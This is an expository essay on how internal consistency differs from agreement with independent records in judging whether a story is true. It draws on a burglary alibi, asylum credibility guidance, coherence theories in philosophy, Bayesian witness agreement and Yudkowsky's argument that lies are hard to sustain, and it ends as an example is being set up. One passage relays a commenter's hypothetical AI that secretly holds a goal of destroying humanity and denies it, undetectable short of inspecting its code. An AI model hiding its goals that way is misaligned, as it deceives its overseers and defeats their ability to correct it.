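# Internal consistency versus agreement with checkable facts: where lying becomes hard

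## What it means for a story to be consistent, and to fit the facts

Someone who didn't see the events in a story can test it in two ways. The first is to check its internal consistency, meaning whether any part of the story contradicts another. The second is to compare it with receipts, logs, measurements and physical traces that the questioner can consult without relying on the speaker. A story can pass the first test and still be entirely false. Police officers, courts and asylum authorities use both tests on people, and the difference between the tests also matters when people judge answers from an AI system, most of which they cannot check.

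Suppose the police question a suspect about a burglary that happened at eight in the evening. The suspect claims to have been at a restaurant on the other side of town. The account comes down to five parts, each of them either true or false:

1. The suspect was at the restaurant at eight.
2. The suspect paid by card.
3. The suspect had their phone with them.
4. The phone used the mast near the restaurant.
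5. The suspect ate with Sam, a friend.

Three records might bear on this. The bank has a statement of the suspect's card payments, and the phone company has a log of which mast the phone used and when. Somebody may also have called the suspect at eight and got an answer, in which case the phone company has an entry for the call and the caller can say whose voice it was. "Record" here means any lasting trace that establishes a fact, including a fingerprint or a temperature reading as well as a document.

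### Consistency and coherence

An account is internally consistent when no statement in it contradicts another or, as logicians put it, when all its statements could be true together. The restaurant account is consistent. It would become inconsistent if the suspect added that the phone had spent the evening on its charger at home, because the suspect has already claimed to have had it at the restaurant.

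Contradictions in real stories are often indirect. "My phone was at home" and "my phone used the mast near the restaurant" contradict each other only if you assume, as most people do, that a phone connects to a mast within range. Whether a questioner judges a story consistent therefore depends a little on what they know. Someone who doesn't know how phone networks work could hear both statements and notice nothing wrong.

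Coherence requires more than consistency. Philosophers typically take it to have three components, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*: logical consistency, explanatory relations between the statements, and inductive relations, in which some statements make others more likely without explaining them. The restaurant account has all three. A plan to meet Sam would explain why the suspect was at the restaurant, and being there with a phone explains the use of that mast. Eating at a restaurant also makes a card payment fairly likely. The account "I was at the restaurant, my phone is blue, Sam has a brother" is consistent, but its statements don't support each other.

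A detective could judge both properties from a transcript alone, without checking anything outside it. This is convenient, but it limits what the detective can learn, because an invented account of an evening at home watching a film could pass as well as a true one.

### What a record settles

Checking whether a story fits the facts requires evidence from outside the transcript. If the bank statement shows a payment to the restaurant that evening, the claim about the card fits. If it shows none, the account contradicts the record, and the suspect has to change it, perhaps by saying that the payment was in cash or that Sam paid. Deception researchers use the term "statement-evidence consistency" for agreement between what a speaker says and the records the questioner holds.

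The bank statement shows only that somebody used the card, and the suspect could have lent it to Sam. The mast log shows only that the phone was in the neighbourhood. The suspect could have been in the bar next door, or across town while Sam carried the phone. If the person whose call was answered at eight recognised the suspect's voice, then the suspect was with the phone, and the mast log shows roughly where. None of the three records shows whether Sam was at the table.

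Several versions of the evening can fit even a good set of records. A completion is a way of filling in every detail of a story without breaking a known rule or contradicting a record. One way to examine the claim that lies are hard to sustain is to count the completions that remain possible for a lie.

### When a fact is checkable

A checkable fact is one that the questioner can find out without relying on the speaker, and that the speaker cannot alter. For the fact to be useful against a particular story, the story must also include or imply a claim about it. Evidence that fails just one of these four conditions is easy to find.

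- The questioner can reach it. The restaurant had a camera over the door, but the system records over its footage after a week and the police arrived on the tenth day. There is still a fact about who walked in. Nobody can look it up.
- The speaker does not supply it. The suspect produces a photograph of a receipt. A detective who accepts the photograph is taking the suspect's word a second time. If the detective then goes to the restaurant and finds the same entry in the till's own records, that entry is checkable, and the photograph merely helped to find it.
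- The speaker cannot alter it. The suspect keeps a public online calendar with an entry for dinner with Sam at eight. The detective can read it without any help, but the suspect could have typed it in the morning after the burglary.
- The story implies something definite about it. The detective has the complete bank statement, but the suspect says only that somebody must have paid somehow, perhaps Sam. Every possible bank statement fits that.

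A speaker usually has little influence over what records banks and phone companies keep, but a great deal over how specific the story is. A bank statement can test the claim "I paid by card" but not the vaguer "somebody paid," so liars have some control over whether the facts can expose them.

The conditions are also matters of degree. A suspect who works for the phone company might be able to edit the log, and a determined forger can alter records that most people can't. For ordinary purposes, the record only needs to be much harder to alter than the story.

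### Four comparisons that go by one name

Lay people and legal professionals tend to treat inconsistency as a sign of lying, but experiments support this belief only weakly. Part of the difficulty is that deception researchers use "consistency" for four different comparisons.

| Kind of consistency | What the researcher compares | How the restaurant account might fail | Needs anything beyond the speakers' own words? |
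|---|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Details from a single interview | The phone is in the suspect's pocket early in the interview and at home by the end | No |
| Between repeated statements | Two or more interviews with the same person | Dinner is at eight on Monday and at nine on Thursday | No |
| Between suspects | Separate interviews with people who share a story | The suspect remembers paying, and Sam remembers paying | No, though it takes a second speaker |
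| Between statement and evidence | An interview and the records | The suspect claims a card payment that the bank statement does not show | Yes |

When researchers interview people more than once, they often count repetitions, omissions (details dropped from the later statement) and commissions (details that appear only in the later one), as well as contradictions. If the suspect remembers on Thursday that a waiter dropped a tray, that is a commission. If the suspect doesn't mention the card payment the second time, that is an omission. Neither contradicts anything, so the account is still internally consistent in the strict sense, but someone rating how well the two interviews overlap might give it a lower score. A finding that liars were "more consistent" may therefore just mean that they repeated themselves more.

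Comparing suspects raises a separate problem, because agreement between two people feels like outside confirmation. It is outside confirmation only if they are independent sources, meaning that the only link between their reports is the fact they both report, with no copying or collusion. The suspect and Sam are friends and may have had a week to settle on a version. If they did, their agreement is evidence of that conversation and very little else. A waiter who knows neither of them and remembers the table could independently confirm their story. The waiter's account is also verbal, but it doesn't come from someone whose story is in question, and researchers would class it with the fingerprints, as evidence to check the statement against.

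### How asylum authorities draw the line

These distinctions are unusually hard for asylum officers to apply, because an applicant's own statements may be the only evidence, and officers can seldom make enquiries about one person in the country where the events happened. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) writes guidance for these officers. Its *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024) treats consistency and fit with the facts as two tests, each with its own name.

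To assess internal credibility, the officer checks whether the applicant's statements and submitted documents give enough detail and contain no unexplained contradictions. To assess external credibility, the officer compares the statements with evidence available to the authority, such as expert reports and country-of-origin information (research on the laws, politics and events of the place the applicant left). Plausibility is a separate heading with many warnings, including that unlikely events do happen and that an officer may use implausibility only alongside other indicators. The officer must not consider tone of voice or eye contact.

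A document belongs on the internal side if the applicant supplied it. In one of the guide's worked cases, an activist submits a copy of a document that supposedly comes from a justice ministry. The officer cannot establish which office issued it and finds flaws in its form and content. The guide concludes that the copy may prove too little on its own, and that the officer should hear the activist's explanation and weigh it with everything else.

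Some evidence fails the other conditions. Applicants can edit or delete their social media posts, so the guide suggests that officers save a dated copy of any post they mean to use. Country information may not exist, because nobody reports what happens to some marginalised groups or because the situation is changing too fast, and the guide warns officers against automatically holding the lack of information against the applicant. Even good country information can seldom establish that a particular event happened to a particular person. A report on forced recruitment in a province fits a man's story that an armed group tried to recruit him there, but it would fit equally well if he had borrowed the story from a neighbour.

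Injuries are harder to invent. In another of the guide's cases, a young man says that guards in a detention centre beat the soles of his feet with a hose. Reception officers referred him to an orthopaedic doctor, who saw him twice, took X-rays and concluded that only severe external trauma could have caused the condition. The guide accepts this as support for severe mistreatment, but cautions that medical findings cannot by themselves confirm the circumstances of an injury. As with the mast log, the evidence establishes one fact, the trauma to his feet, but not who caused it.

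However, the guide counts statements by family members as external evidence, so its boundary does not quite match the one between words and records. Relatives who fled together are hardly independent sources. When the same young man's younger brother gives a much vaguer account of why they left, the guide advises the officer to treat the two versions as reasonably consistent, since the elder brother witnessed some of the events and the younger was a child who heard about them from their mother. That seems sensible, but it still compares two people's accounts without checking either against a record.

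European law contained both tests before the guide spelled them out. The directive in force in 2024 required an applicant's statements to be coherent and plausible, and not to conflict with the available information relevant to the case. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024) replaced the directive from 1 July 2026. The EUAA's *Practical Guide on Qualification for International Protection* (2026), written for the new rules, still refers officers to the 2024 guide on assessing credibility. These guides do not bind national authorities, but European courts often refer to them, as the EUAA (2026) noted when it published the new one.

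### Where the burden falls

The liar's burden is the extra work or risk that a liar bears and a truthful speaker does not. Records create this burden. Someone who really ate at the restaurant produced the bank entry by paying and the mast entry by carrying a phone, so the story fits both without effort. A suspect who was elsewhere has to know what the records show, guess, or avoid details that could be checked against them. Liars do seem to avoid such details. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) found that people who lied about how they had spent a recent half hour gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers and just as many uncheckable ones.

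When no record is within reach, the liar still has to remember the story, match it to Sam's and answer questions that neither of them prepared for. But a truthful speaker has to remember things too, and often misremembers them, while someone who has already invented one consistent evening can presumably invent a little more of it on request. So although many people assume that long enough questioning will break a false story, it is unclear whether a liar carries any burden except where a claim can be checked against a fact.

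## Why consistency alone does not show that a story is true

A questioner who has no records to check can still ask whether a story is consistent. Philosophers disagree about how much weight consistency deserves, and one of their clearest exchanges took place in the early 1930s within the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base all knowledge on logic and observation. Otto Neurath, a social scientist in the Circle, had come to think that a statement is correct if it fits with the statements science already accepts. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, thought this would count far too many statements as correct, and he used a fairy tale to make the point in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934).

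### Schlick's fairy tale

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. According to the coherence view, a statement is true if it agrees with the other statements in a system.
2. A statement can agree with others without repeating them. It only has to be compatible with them, so truth on this view comes down to the absence of contradiction.
3. A careful author can write a fairy tale that never contradicts itself.
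4. The tale might still contradict what astronomers or historians report. The author can prevent that by placing the whole story on a distant star, where nobody can observe anything.
5. The tale now contradicts nothing at all, so the coherence view has to count it as true, on a par with a history book or a chemistry textbook.
6. Nobody believes that. The view therefore needs a further rule about which statements the others must fit, and that rule would be the real test of truth.

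Schlick allowed one exception, pure geometry, where a statement only has to agree with the axioms because geometers who work this way make no claim about the world. Schlick thought able people had overlooked the problem because they took their examples from science, where most statements start from somebody's observations. Consistency looks like a good test there because so few of the statements are made up.

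Someone inventing a story can choose a setting that leaves little to check, as the tale does with its distant star. Suppose the burglary suspect drops the restaurant and claims to have watched a film alone at home with the phone switched off. There is no bank entry or phone mast log to look for, and the suspect can add as many details about the film as the detective likes. This alibi is still easier to check than the tale, because Schlick stipulates that nobody can reach the star, whereas a neighbour may have noticed that the suspect's windows were dark.

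Step 2 is the easiest to attack, since most defenders of coherence want more than consistency. Laurence BonJour, who published an influential modern defence in 1985, also considered how many statements support one another, how strongly, whether the system splits into unconnected parts, and how many anomalies it leaves unexplained. This higher standard excludes a list of unrelated remarks, but it doesn't exclude a good novel, in which the events explain each other and very little happens without a reason. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that the coherence of a novel or a daydream, however detailed it is, gives us no reason at all to take its contents as fact. Roche quotes the passage at length in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*.

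### Two objections with different remedies

Schlick's argument contains two objections that philosophers now treat separately. Olsson (2025) calls them the isolation objection and the alternative-systems objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

The isolation objection is that a system of statements, such as the tale on the distant star, can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. Coherence is a relation between statements, so examining it alone doesn't show whether anything outside the statements produced them.

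The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Schlick reached this objection by moving the tale from the star to Earth and imagining that its author insists astronomers and historians correct their statements to match. The coherence view has no rule against this. Anyone with a set of conflicting statements can restore consistency by dropping some of them, or by dropping others instead, and each choice leaves a consistent system that is incompatible with the rest.

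Evidence that answers one of these objections may not answer the other. The isolation objection applies when a detective has only the transcript of the restaurant story. A bank statement showing a payment to the restaurant would answer it by connecting the story to at least one event. But the payment would fit whether the suspect ate there or Sam borrowed the card, so the detective would still have two coherent stories to choose from.

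Some early defenders of coherence saw this problem but thought they could accept it. In 1909, the British philosopher F. H. Bradley considered whether someone could imagine a world more orderly than the one we perceive and then dismiss perception as error. According to Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, Bradley answered that for every feature we can imagine, we can equally well imagine a contrary one, so the imagined features cancel out and give us no reason to doubt what we perceive. Bradley seems to concede here that coherent alternatives are easy to find. His defence works only because he can rely on something besides imagination.

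Stern argues that later critics attacked an aim Bradley did not have. Bradley took it for granted that experience causes many of our beliefs. But perception and memory are fallible and sometimes conflict, so we need a way to decide which of the resulting beliefs to keep. Bradley proposed keeping the ones that make the whole picture most orderly. Detectives do much the same when they sort through conflicting witness statements. This is a reasonable use of coherence, but it assumes that most of the statements came from people who were there.

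### Is a record only another statement?

Neurath had a reply to all this before Schlick wrote. In *Sociology and Physicalism*, which appears in the anthology *Logical Positivism*, he held that we compare statements with other statements, and never with experiences or "the world." To check the card payment, the detective reads a line on the bank statement, which amounts to the statement that this card paid this restaurant on this date, and compares it with the suspect's sentence. The detective never compares either sentence with the evening itself. If Neurath is right, checking a story just means adding more statements and looking for contradictions again.

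Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, also denied that observation records deserve special protection. The Vienna Circle called these records "protocol sentences", and some members hoped that science could begin from protocol sentences that needed no checking. Neurath imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand writes that there was nothing in the room at 3:16 except a table, while the right hand writes that there was nothing except a bird. At least one of these records must be rejected, and we may be unable to tell which.

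Any record may turn out to be the one to discard. Neurath pictured a sorting machine whose gears embody the laws and records that people have accepted so far. If a new sentence produces a contradiction, a bell rings, and the operator must replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. It makes no difference whose sentences go in. In his best-known image, Neurath compares us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock.

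Much of this is true. Banks make errors, and a detective who defends a bank statement against the suspect's objections will cite the bank's procedures, which means relying on more claims. Schlick accepted much of this too. He thought every written record is a hypothesis, because the writer may have lied or the printer may have made a mistake. In his view, only a momentary observation such as "here now blue" is certain, and it lasts only while the observer is looking. Once the observer writes it down, it becomes a fallible record like any other.

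Schlick's answer therefore depended on where a statement comes from, not on finding infallible records. Suppose we ignore origins and keep whichever statements require the fewest changes to the rest. We first have to decide which statements to consider. If we include everything that anyone has ever asserted, we include jokes and deliberate deceptions. To leave those out, we have to ask how each statement came about, and by then we have already decided how far to trust it. Similarly, we accept a widely reported fact of geography without investigating it because, according to Schlick, we know how such reports come about, not because so many people agree.

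Schlick imagined a case in which all the books you read and all the teachers you hear agree perfectly with one another but contradict much of what you observe. On the coherence view, you would have to give up your own observations, because they are few and fragmentary and the books are many. Schlick wrote that he would never do this and would sooner conclude that everyone else was dreaming.

Neurath is right that a bank entry enters the comparison as a statement and that we can reject it, but that doesn't make it equivalent to the suspect's sentence, because the two depend on what happened that evening in different ways. If nobody had used the card at the restaurant, there would very probably be no entry, whereas a suspect who had been at the burglary would very probably still claim to have been at the restaurant. Comparing the wording of the two statements wouldn't reveal this difference.

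Neurath could rightly answer that we learn how banks work from other statements, but those statements don't come from the suspect, and at almost any point the detective can stop reading and check the restaurant's till. Neurath's own practice also allowed for such checks. A proper protocol sentence had to name the observer, the time and the place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, this lets other people ask whether the observer was hallucinating or the instrument was faulty, which are questions about a record's origin. Neurath and Schlick still disagreed over whether a person's own observations should be the final test, but very little in a burglary inquiry depends on that.

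### Observation, and the limits of a crossword clue

Later philosophers who built their theories on coherence mostly conceded that it was not enough and gave observation a special place. Lewis applied the coherence test only to "supposed facts asserted," meaning things somebody reports or seems to remember, and thought each needed some credibility of its own. Stern quotes him as saying that judgements without any support from experience gain nothing by "leaning up against one another."

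In 1973, Nicholas Rescher proposed a procedure that starts from "truth-candidates", which are propositions with something in their favour. The procedure finds every consistent set of candidates to which no other candidate can be added without a contradiction, then picks the most plausible set. If the suspect claims a card payment and the bank statement shows none, one set keeps the claim and another keeps the bank's record. Both sets are consistent, so choosing between them requires judging which is more plausible.

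BonJour gave a special role to beliefs that simply occur to us, as when we look out of the window and believe that it is raining. He held that a system of beliefs was justified only if it included principles that treat a reasonable variety of these beliefs as highly reliable. He later gave up the coherence theory.

Paul Thagard's version shows most clearly why some claims need support that doesn't come from coherence. Thagard asks us to sort a set of claims into those we accept and those we reject. If one claim explains another, we should accept both or reject both. If two claims contradict each other, we should accept one and reject the other. The best sorting satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. But if we reverse that sorting, rejecting everything we accepted and accepting everything we rejected, it satisfies exactly the same constraints, because they depend only on whether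 two claims are sorted together or apart. Thagard breaks the tie with a principle of data priority, which gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often classify theories like these as "weak foundationalism," the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but cannot create support from nothing.

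Susan Haack compared justifying a belief to solving a crossword. The solver relies on both the clues, which stand for experience, and the crossing entries, which stand for our other beliefs. Schlick's fairy tale would be like a grid whose words all cross correctly but were filled in without looking at the clues.

A crossword's clues can allow two different answers. The *New York Times* crossword for 5 November 1996, the day of the US presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, had a clue about the lead story in the next day's newspaper. The answer was the winner's name followed by "elected," and both CLINTON and BOBDOLE fitted. Jeremiah Farrell, who created the puzzle, wrote every crossing clue to work with either name. For instance, the first letter of the name was also the first letter of a three-letter black Halloween animal, which could be a cat or a bat. A solver could satisfy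 every clue and still have the wrong winner, and only the vote count could show which answer was true.

The clues in that puzzle were genuine, but they fit both answers. A payment entry has the same weakness if the question is whether the suspect or Sam used the card. A record favours one version of events only if it is more likely under that version than under the other, and this can be put in numbers.

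### What agreement between witnesses is worth

Lewis thought that several unreliable witnesses could establish something if they independently told the same story. There is normally one way to tell the truth about a matter and a great many ways to get it wrong, so witnesses who were all inventing things would be unlikely to invent the same thing. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

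Let A be the claim that the suspect was at the restaurant at eight, and suppose the detective initially gives it a probability of 0.1. Some waiters then report that the suspect was there. Each of them would report this with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the report is four times likelier if A is true. To find the effect of a report, write the probability as odds and multiply by four:

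- A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9.
- One report makes the odds 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 0.31.
- A second independent report makes them 16 to 9, which is 16/25, or 0.64.
- A third makes them 64 to 9, which is 64/73, or 0.88.

If the second waiter saw nothing and repeats whatever the first one reports, the second report would follow the first whether or not A is true. The detective should therefore multiply the odds by one, which leaves the probability at 0.31, and twenty more such waiters would not change it. Finally, if the waiters are independent but would report seeing the suspect just as often if A were false as if it were true, each report again multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 0.1.

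| Agreeing reports | Independent, four times likelier if true | All copied from the first | Independent but worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

In each row with at least two reports, the witnesses agree completely and on the same thing, so someone who read only the transcripts could not tell the columns apart. Philosophers have proposed many more sophisticated measures of coherence, but nearly all of them depend only on the content of the reports, so they can't separate the columns either. One divides the probability that both reports are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 1 for any two reports that match exactly. Another divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives 10 for two reports of something with a probability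 of 0.1. Both scores are the same whether the second waiter saw the suspect, copied the first waiter or tossed a coin.

Even if the witnesses are independent and have some credibility, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 proof by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that uses two sets of three claims. One set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are not very reliable, but the other is more likely when they are more reliable, so no fixed coherence score can rank the pair correctly in both cases. Coherence can still be a useful rough guide, since computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one.

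### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis and BonJour came to disagree about the worthless waiters. Lewis insisted that agreement can add nothing unless each report has at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied that Lewis's own example showed the opposite. He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are known to be habitual liars.

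Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. In the version for two witnesses, E₁ and E₂ are the first and second witnesses' reports that A, and ¬A means A is false. P(A | E₁) is the probability of A given the first report. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Olsson's result concerns three conditions.

- **Conditional independence:** P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A). Once we know whether A is true, the first report tells us nothing more about whether the second will come.
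- **Nonfoundationalism:** P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A). Neither report has any effect by itself.
- **Coherence justification:** P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A). The two reports together do make A more probable.

Contrary to BonJour's claim, Olsson proved that three conditions can't all hold: each of two reports, E₁ and E₂, leaves the probability of A unchanged on its own; the reports are conditionally independent given whether A is true; and together they raise the probability of A (coherence justification). By Bayes's theorem, a report that leaves the probability of A unchanged must be equally likely whether A is true or false, so each report on its own multiplies the odds of A by one. Conditional independence means that the second report still multiplies them by one after the first has come in. Therefore P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), which contradicts coherence justification.

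Many people find it hard to believe that consistency alone doesn't show a story is true when they think about an actual case. Suppose there are ten suspects, each with a probability of 0.1, and twenty witnesses who have never met all name Smith. Even if we have no idea whether any of them is honest, it seems that Smith must be guilty. Roche sets out Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji's explanation for this reaction, which is that having no idea whether a witness is honest is different from knowing that the witness's word is worthless. An honest witness always names Smith when Smith is guilty, while a liar never does, and names Smith only about one time in nine when someone else is guilty. For the report to carry no information, a witness must therefore be nine times likelier to be a liar than a truth-teller. If we think the two are equally likely, we already trust the witness a fair amount, and one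 report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. A second raises it to 0.9.

Roche thinks that BonJour may have meant something Lewis could accept, in which case they hardly disagreed about witnesses. Olsson takes a witness with no credibility to be one whose report leaves the probability unchanged. Roche suggests that BonJour meant a witness whose report is no more likely to be true than false, so that P(A | E₁) is 0.5 or less. The waiters in the first column of the table fit BonJour's description on this reading, because one report brings the probability only to 0.31. They also fit Lewis's description, because that report raises the probability from 0.1. Three such waiters bring it to 0.88.

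Even on this reading, some of what BonJour wrote about habitual liars is wrong. A witness who picks at random among ten suspects is right one time in ten. If two witnesses who are right only one time in twenty independently name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. When witnesses do worse than chance in this way, their agreement is evidence against what they agree on.

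In 2011 Huemer rejected the 1997 argument, which he had previously accepted, and proposed different conditions. He defined independence as requiring only that P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A), so that, given the first report, the second is still more likely if A is true than if it is false. He defined a report as having no credibility of its own if P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A), so that it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness fails to back it up. Huemer proved that coherence justification is compatible with both conditions, but not that it follows from them.

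But ordinary, credible waiters can meet these conditions. If one waiter reports seeing the suspect and the other does not, the first report multiplies the odds by four and the second waiter's silence divides them by four, since silence has a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.8 if it is false. The detective's probability for A returns to 0.1, as Huemer's condition requires. Any witnesses who satisfy this condition must have some credibility in Lewis's sense if their agreement raises the probability of A. P(A | E₁) is a weighted average of the probability of A when the second witness agrees and its probability when the second witness does not. If the first figure is above P(A) and the second equals it, the average must also be above P(A). A defender of Huemer could reply that this credibility comes entirely from the prospect of agreement. That would preserve something of the coherence theory,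 but it would not show that individually worthless reports can together provide evidence.

In an encyclopedia entry, Olsson rejects Huemer's conditions for another reason: conditional independence in the standard sense has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. That is a fair point, although Olsson is a party to the dispute.

In 2021 Ted Poston objected to the probabilistic framework itself, arguing that BonJour's view comes out false only because of it, and that Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence doesn't have this consequence. He may be right, but Thagard's theory includes the principle of data priority, which grants observation reports some acceptability from the start. The theory therefore seems a poor example of agreement creating credibility where there was none.

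None of these replies shows that agreement is valuable when the reports have no connection with the facts. The disagreement is over what it means for a report to have no credibility, and whether a theory of justification has to account for such reports. Roche's main conclusion, on the second question, is that a coherence theory of justified belief could survive Olsson's result, because it may only need to work for people who don't know how reliable they are.

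### Many answers from one speaker

When a single speaker gives many consistent answers, their value as evidence depends on how independent the later answers are of the earlier ones. If the speaker is deliberately lying, they are hardly independent at all. A suspect who has decided to claim an evening at the restaurant will claim it on Monday and again on Thursday, because both answers follow from the same decision. This case corresponds to the copied column of the table. If the suspect's word alone was worth 0.31, it is still worth 0.31 after the tenth interview.

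In a less extreme case, the suspect repeats the earlier answer nine times out of ten regardless of the facts, and otherwise answers afresh with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.2. Ten matching answers would then bring the probability to 0.44, while one additional independent waiter would have brought it to 0.64. The same discount applies whenever several accounts share a source, as with two neighbours who heard the same rumour or two AI models that share training data.

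Repeating an answer is easy, so questioners usually ask for something harder, such as details about the food, the route home and where Sam sat, and look for two answers that conflict. Passing this test is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest speakers pass it more often than liars do. Suppose that honest speakers never contradict themselves and liars do so three times in ten. Then a consistent performance raises the probability that the story is true from 0.31 to 0.39. Suppose instead that honest people sometimes misremember, so that nine in ten pass, and that well-rehearsed liars pass nineteen times in twenty. A consistent performance now lowers the probability slightly, to 0.30. Psychologists have measured which of these cases is closer to reality in experiments with human liars.

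In one respect, failing a consistency check is more informative than passing it. If two of the suspect's answers contradict each other, at least one is false, whatever we assume about liars. But as with Kalon's two notes, the contradiction doesn't show which one to reject, and an honest mistake would produce it as easily as a lie.

Speakers can also make a story more coherent by adding to it. In an example from Olsson's entry, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly, two claims that fit together badly. Rick then reports that Tweety is a penguin, which reconciles them. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994, using a more complicated example, that adding a claim can make a set more coherent but less likely to be true, because three claims are never more likely to all be true than just two of them. Bovens and Olsson later found that this argument leaves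 out the evidence that the reports provide. Rick's report is new evidence, so the larger set can be more probable once we take the reports into account.

That correction depends on Rick being a separate source. Suppose the suspect claims to have paid by card, the bank statement shows no payment, and the suspect then remembers that Sam paid. The new detail makes the story more coherent because it explains the missing entry. But the suspect would have offered some such detail whether or not it was true, so it adds little evidence, and the enlarged story is no more probable than the part of the old one that survives. The detective now has a claim about a different bank account, and Sam's bank may have a record of the payment.

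## The argument that lies are hard to sustain

People often say that one lie leads to another, as when the suspect explained the missing card payment by adding that Sam had paid. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, argues more generally that facts are connected in more ways than a liar can keep track of, so a lie about one fact can conflict with others that the liar never considered.

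### The pebble and the business trip

Yudkowsky imagines handing a geologist a pebble and falsely claiming that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay in California. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or that the sea hasn't worn it enough. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know what a geologist would look for, which is why he chose the example. A liar who knows little about pebbles can't tell which features of this one need explaining away.

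His other example is a conversation. Someone who has been away claims it was a business trip and, to avoid describing it, adds that it involved confidential talks with a major client. The questioner is delighted that the company trusts the liar with them and offers to ring the boss to say thank you. The liar then has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

The questioner can't look up anything that contradicts the first two lies in this conversation, and the claim of confidentiality discourages further questions. Lying becomes harder once the boss comes up, because the boss knows whether there was a trip and the liar doesn't control the boss's answers.

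The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts are linked, so someone who knows one fact can often infer others.
2. A false claim therefore conflicts with some true ones.
3. A questioner can reach some of those true ones.
4. The liar cannot foresee all of them.
5. So a liar runs a risk of exposure that the liar can't fully measure or remove.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody short of a god can tell a perfect lie without any risk, and that honesty or silence exposes a speaker to fewer unknown risks than an outright lie. He concedes that many lies are never discovered, and he doesn't call honesty the best policy.

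### Objections to the four premises

Yudkowsky himself limits the first premise. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but so weakly that no astronomer could tell from studying the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails. Every event may be linked to many others, but only a few of those links are strong enough for anyone to notice. A commenter on the essay thought Yudkowsky had still overestimated them. Yudkowsky had written that a single pebble implies the laws of physics, and the commenter replied that electromagnetic forces hold a pebble together, so a practically identical one might exist under a very different law of gravity. The argument about lying can still hold, because it requires only a few strong links close to the lie, such as the one between carrying a phone and connecting to a mast.

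The second premise fails when the truth and the lie would leave the same traces. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky changed the example to a driveway pebble passed off as a beach pebble. He then reported a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so nobody could tell the two apart, whereas a mountain pebble would have been distinguishable. The correction shows that some lies are safe, but it also supports the fourth premise, because Yudkowsky hadn't known which ones were safe.

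Lies about one's own mind are another exception. A commenter suggested lying about why you did something in the past, especially if your motives were vague and the lie sounds more plausible than the truth. If a motive affected nothing except an act that everybody already knows about, other people have little or nothing to check the lie against.

Several commenters disputed the third premise. One wrote that blatant lies succeed all the time because people don't care enough to check them, and aren't very good at it when they do. Another replied that liars now leave digital trails, which future technology will make much easier to search. Yudkowsky's essay gives examples of such delayed exposure, in which courts convicted rapists years after the crime on evidence the rapists hadn't known they could leave. But a liar often needs only to delay exposure, and the suspect may be content if the alibi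 lasts until the police lose interest.

A different commenter described a hypothetical AI that has modified itself and now has a goal that involves destroying humanity, but denies it. The commenter could see no way to expose the lie until the AI began to pursue the goal, unless someone had a lie detector or could examine the AI's source code. The second premise holds here, because the false claim conflicts with a fact about the state of the program, but the questioner can't access or interpret that fact. The same is true of a human liar whose brain contains evidence that nobody knows how to read.

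The fourth premise is true, but a liar doesn't have to foresee every fact that conflicts with the lie, only the ones that this particular questioner will check. The story about the business trip would have worked on somebody who never rang the boss. When Yudkowsky quoted Sir Walter Scott on the tangled web we weave when we first practise to deceive, two commenters replied with verses about how much easier it gets with practice. Practice probably does help liars to stay calm and anticipate common questions, but they won't learn from it which cameras were working.

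### Counting what is left of an alibi

Whether these objections succeed depends on the lie, so it helps to have a way to measure how exposed a particular lie is. For a small story we can count the completions. Suppose the suspect, who was really somewhere else, has so far claimed only to have been at the restaurant at eight. The other four details of the story are still open: whether the suspect paid by card, had the phone, and ate with Sam, and whether the phone used the mast near the restaurant. Two rules connect the details:

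- If the suspect was at the restaurant and had the phone, the phone used the nearby mast.
- If the suspect was at the restaurant, the suspect ate with Sam. (Assume that the suspect would never have gone there alone.)

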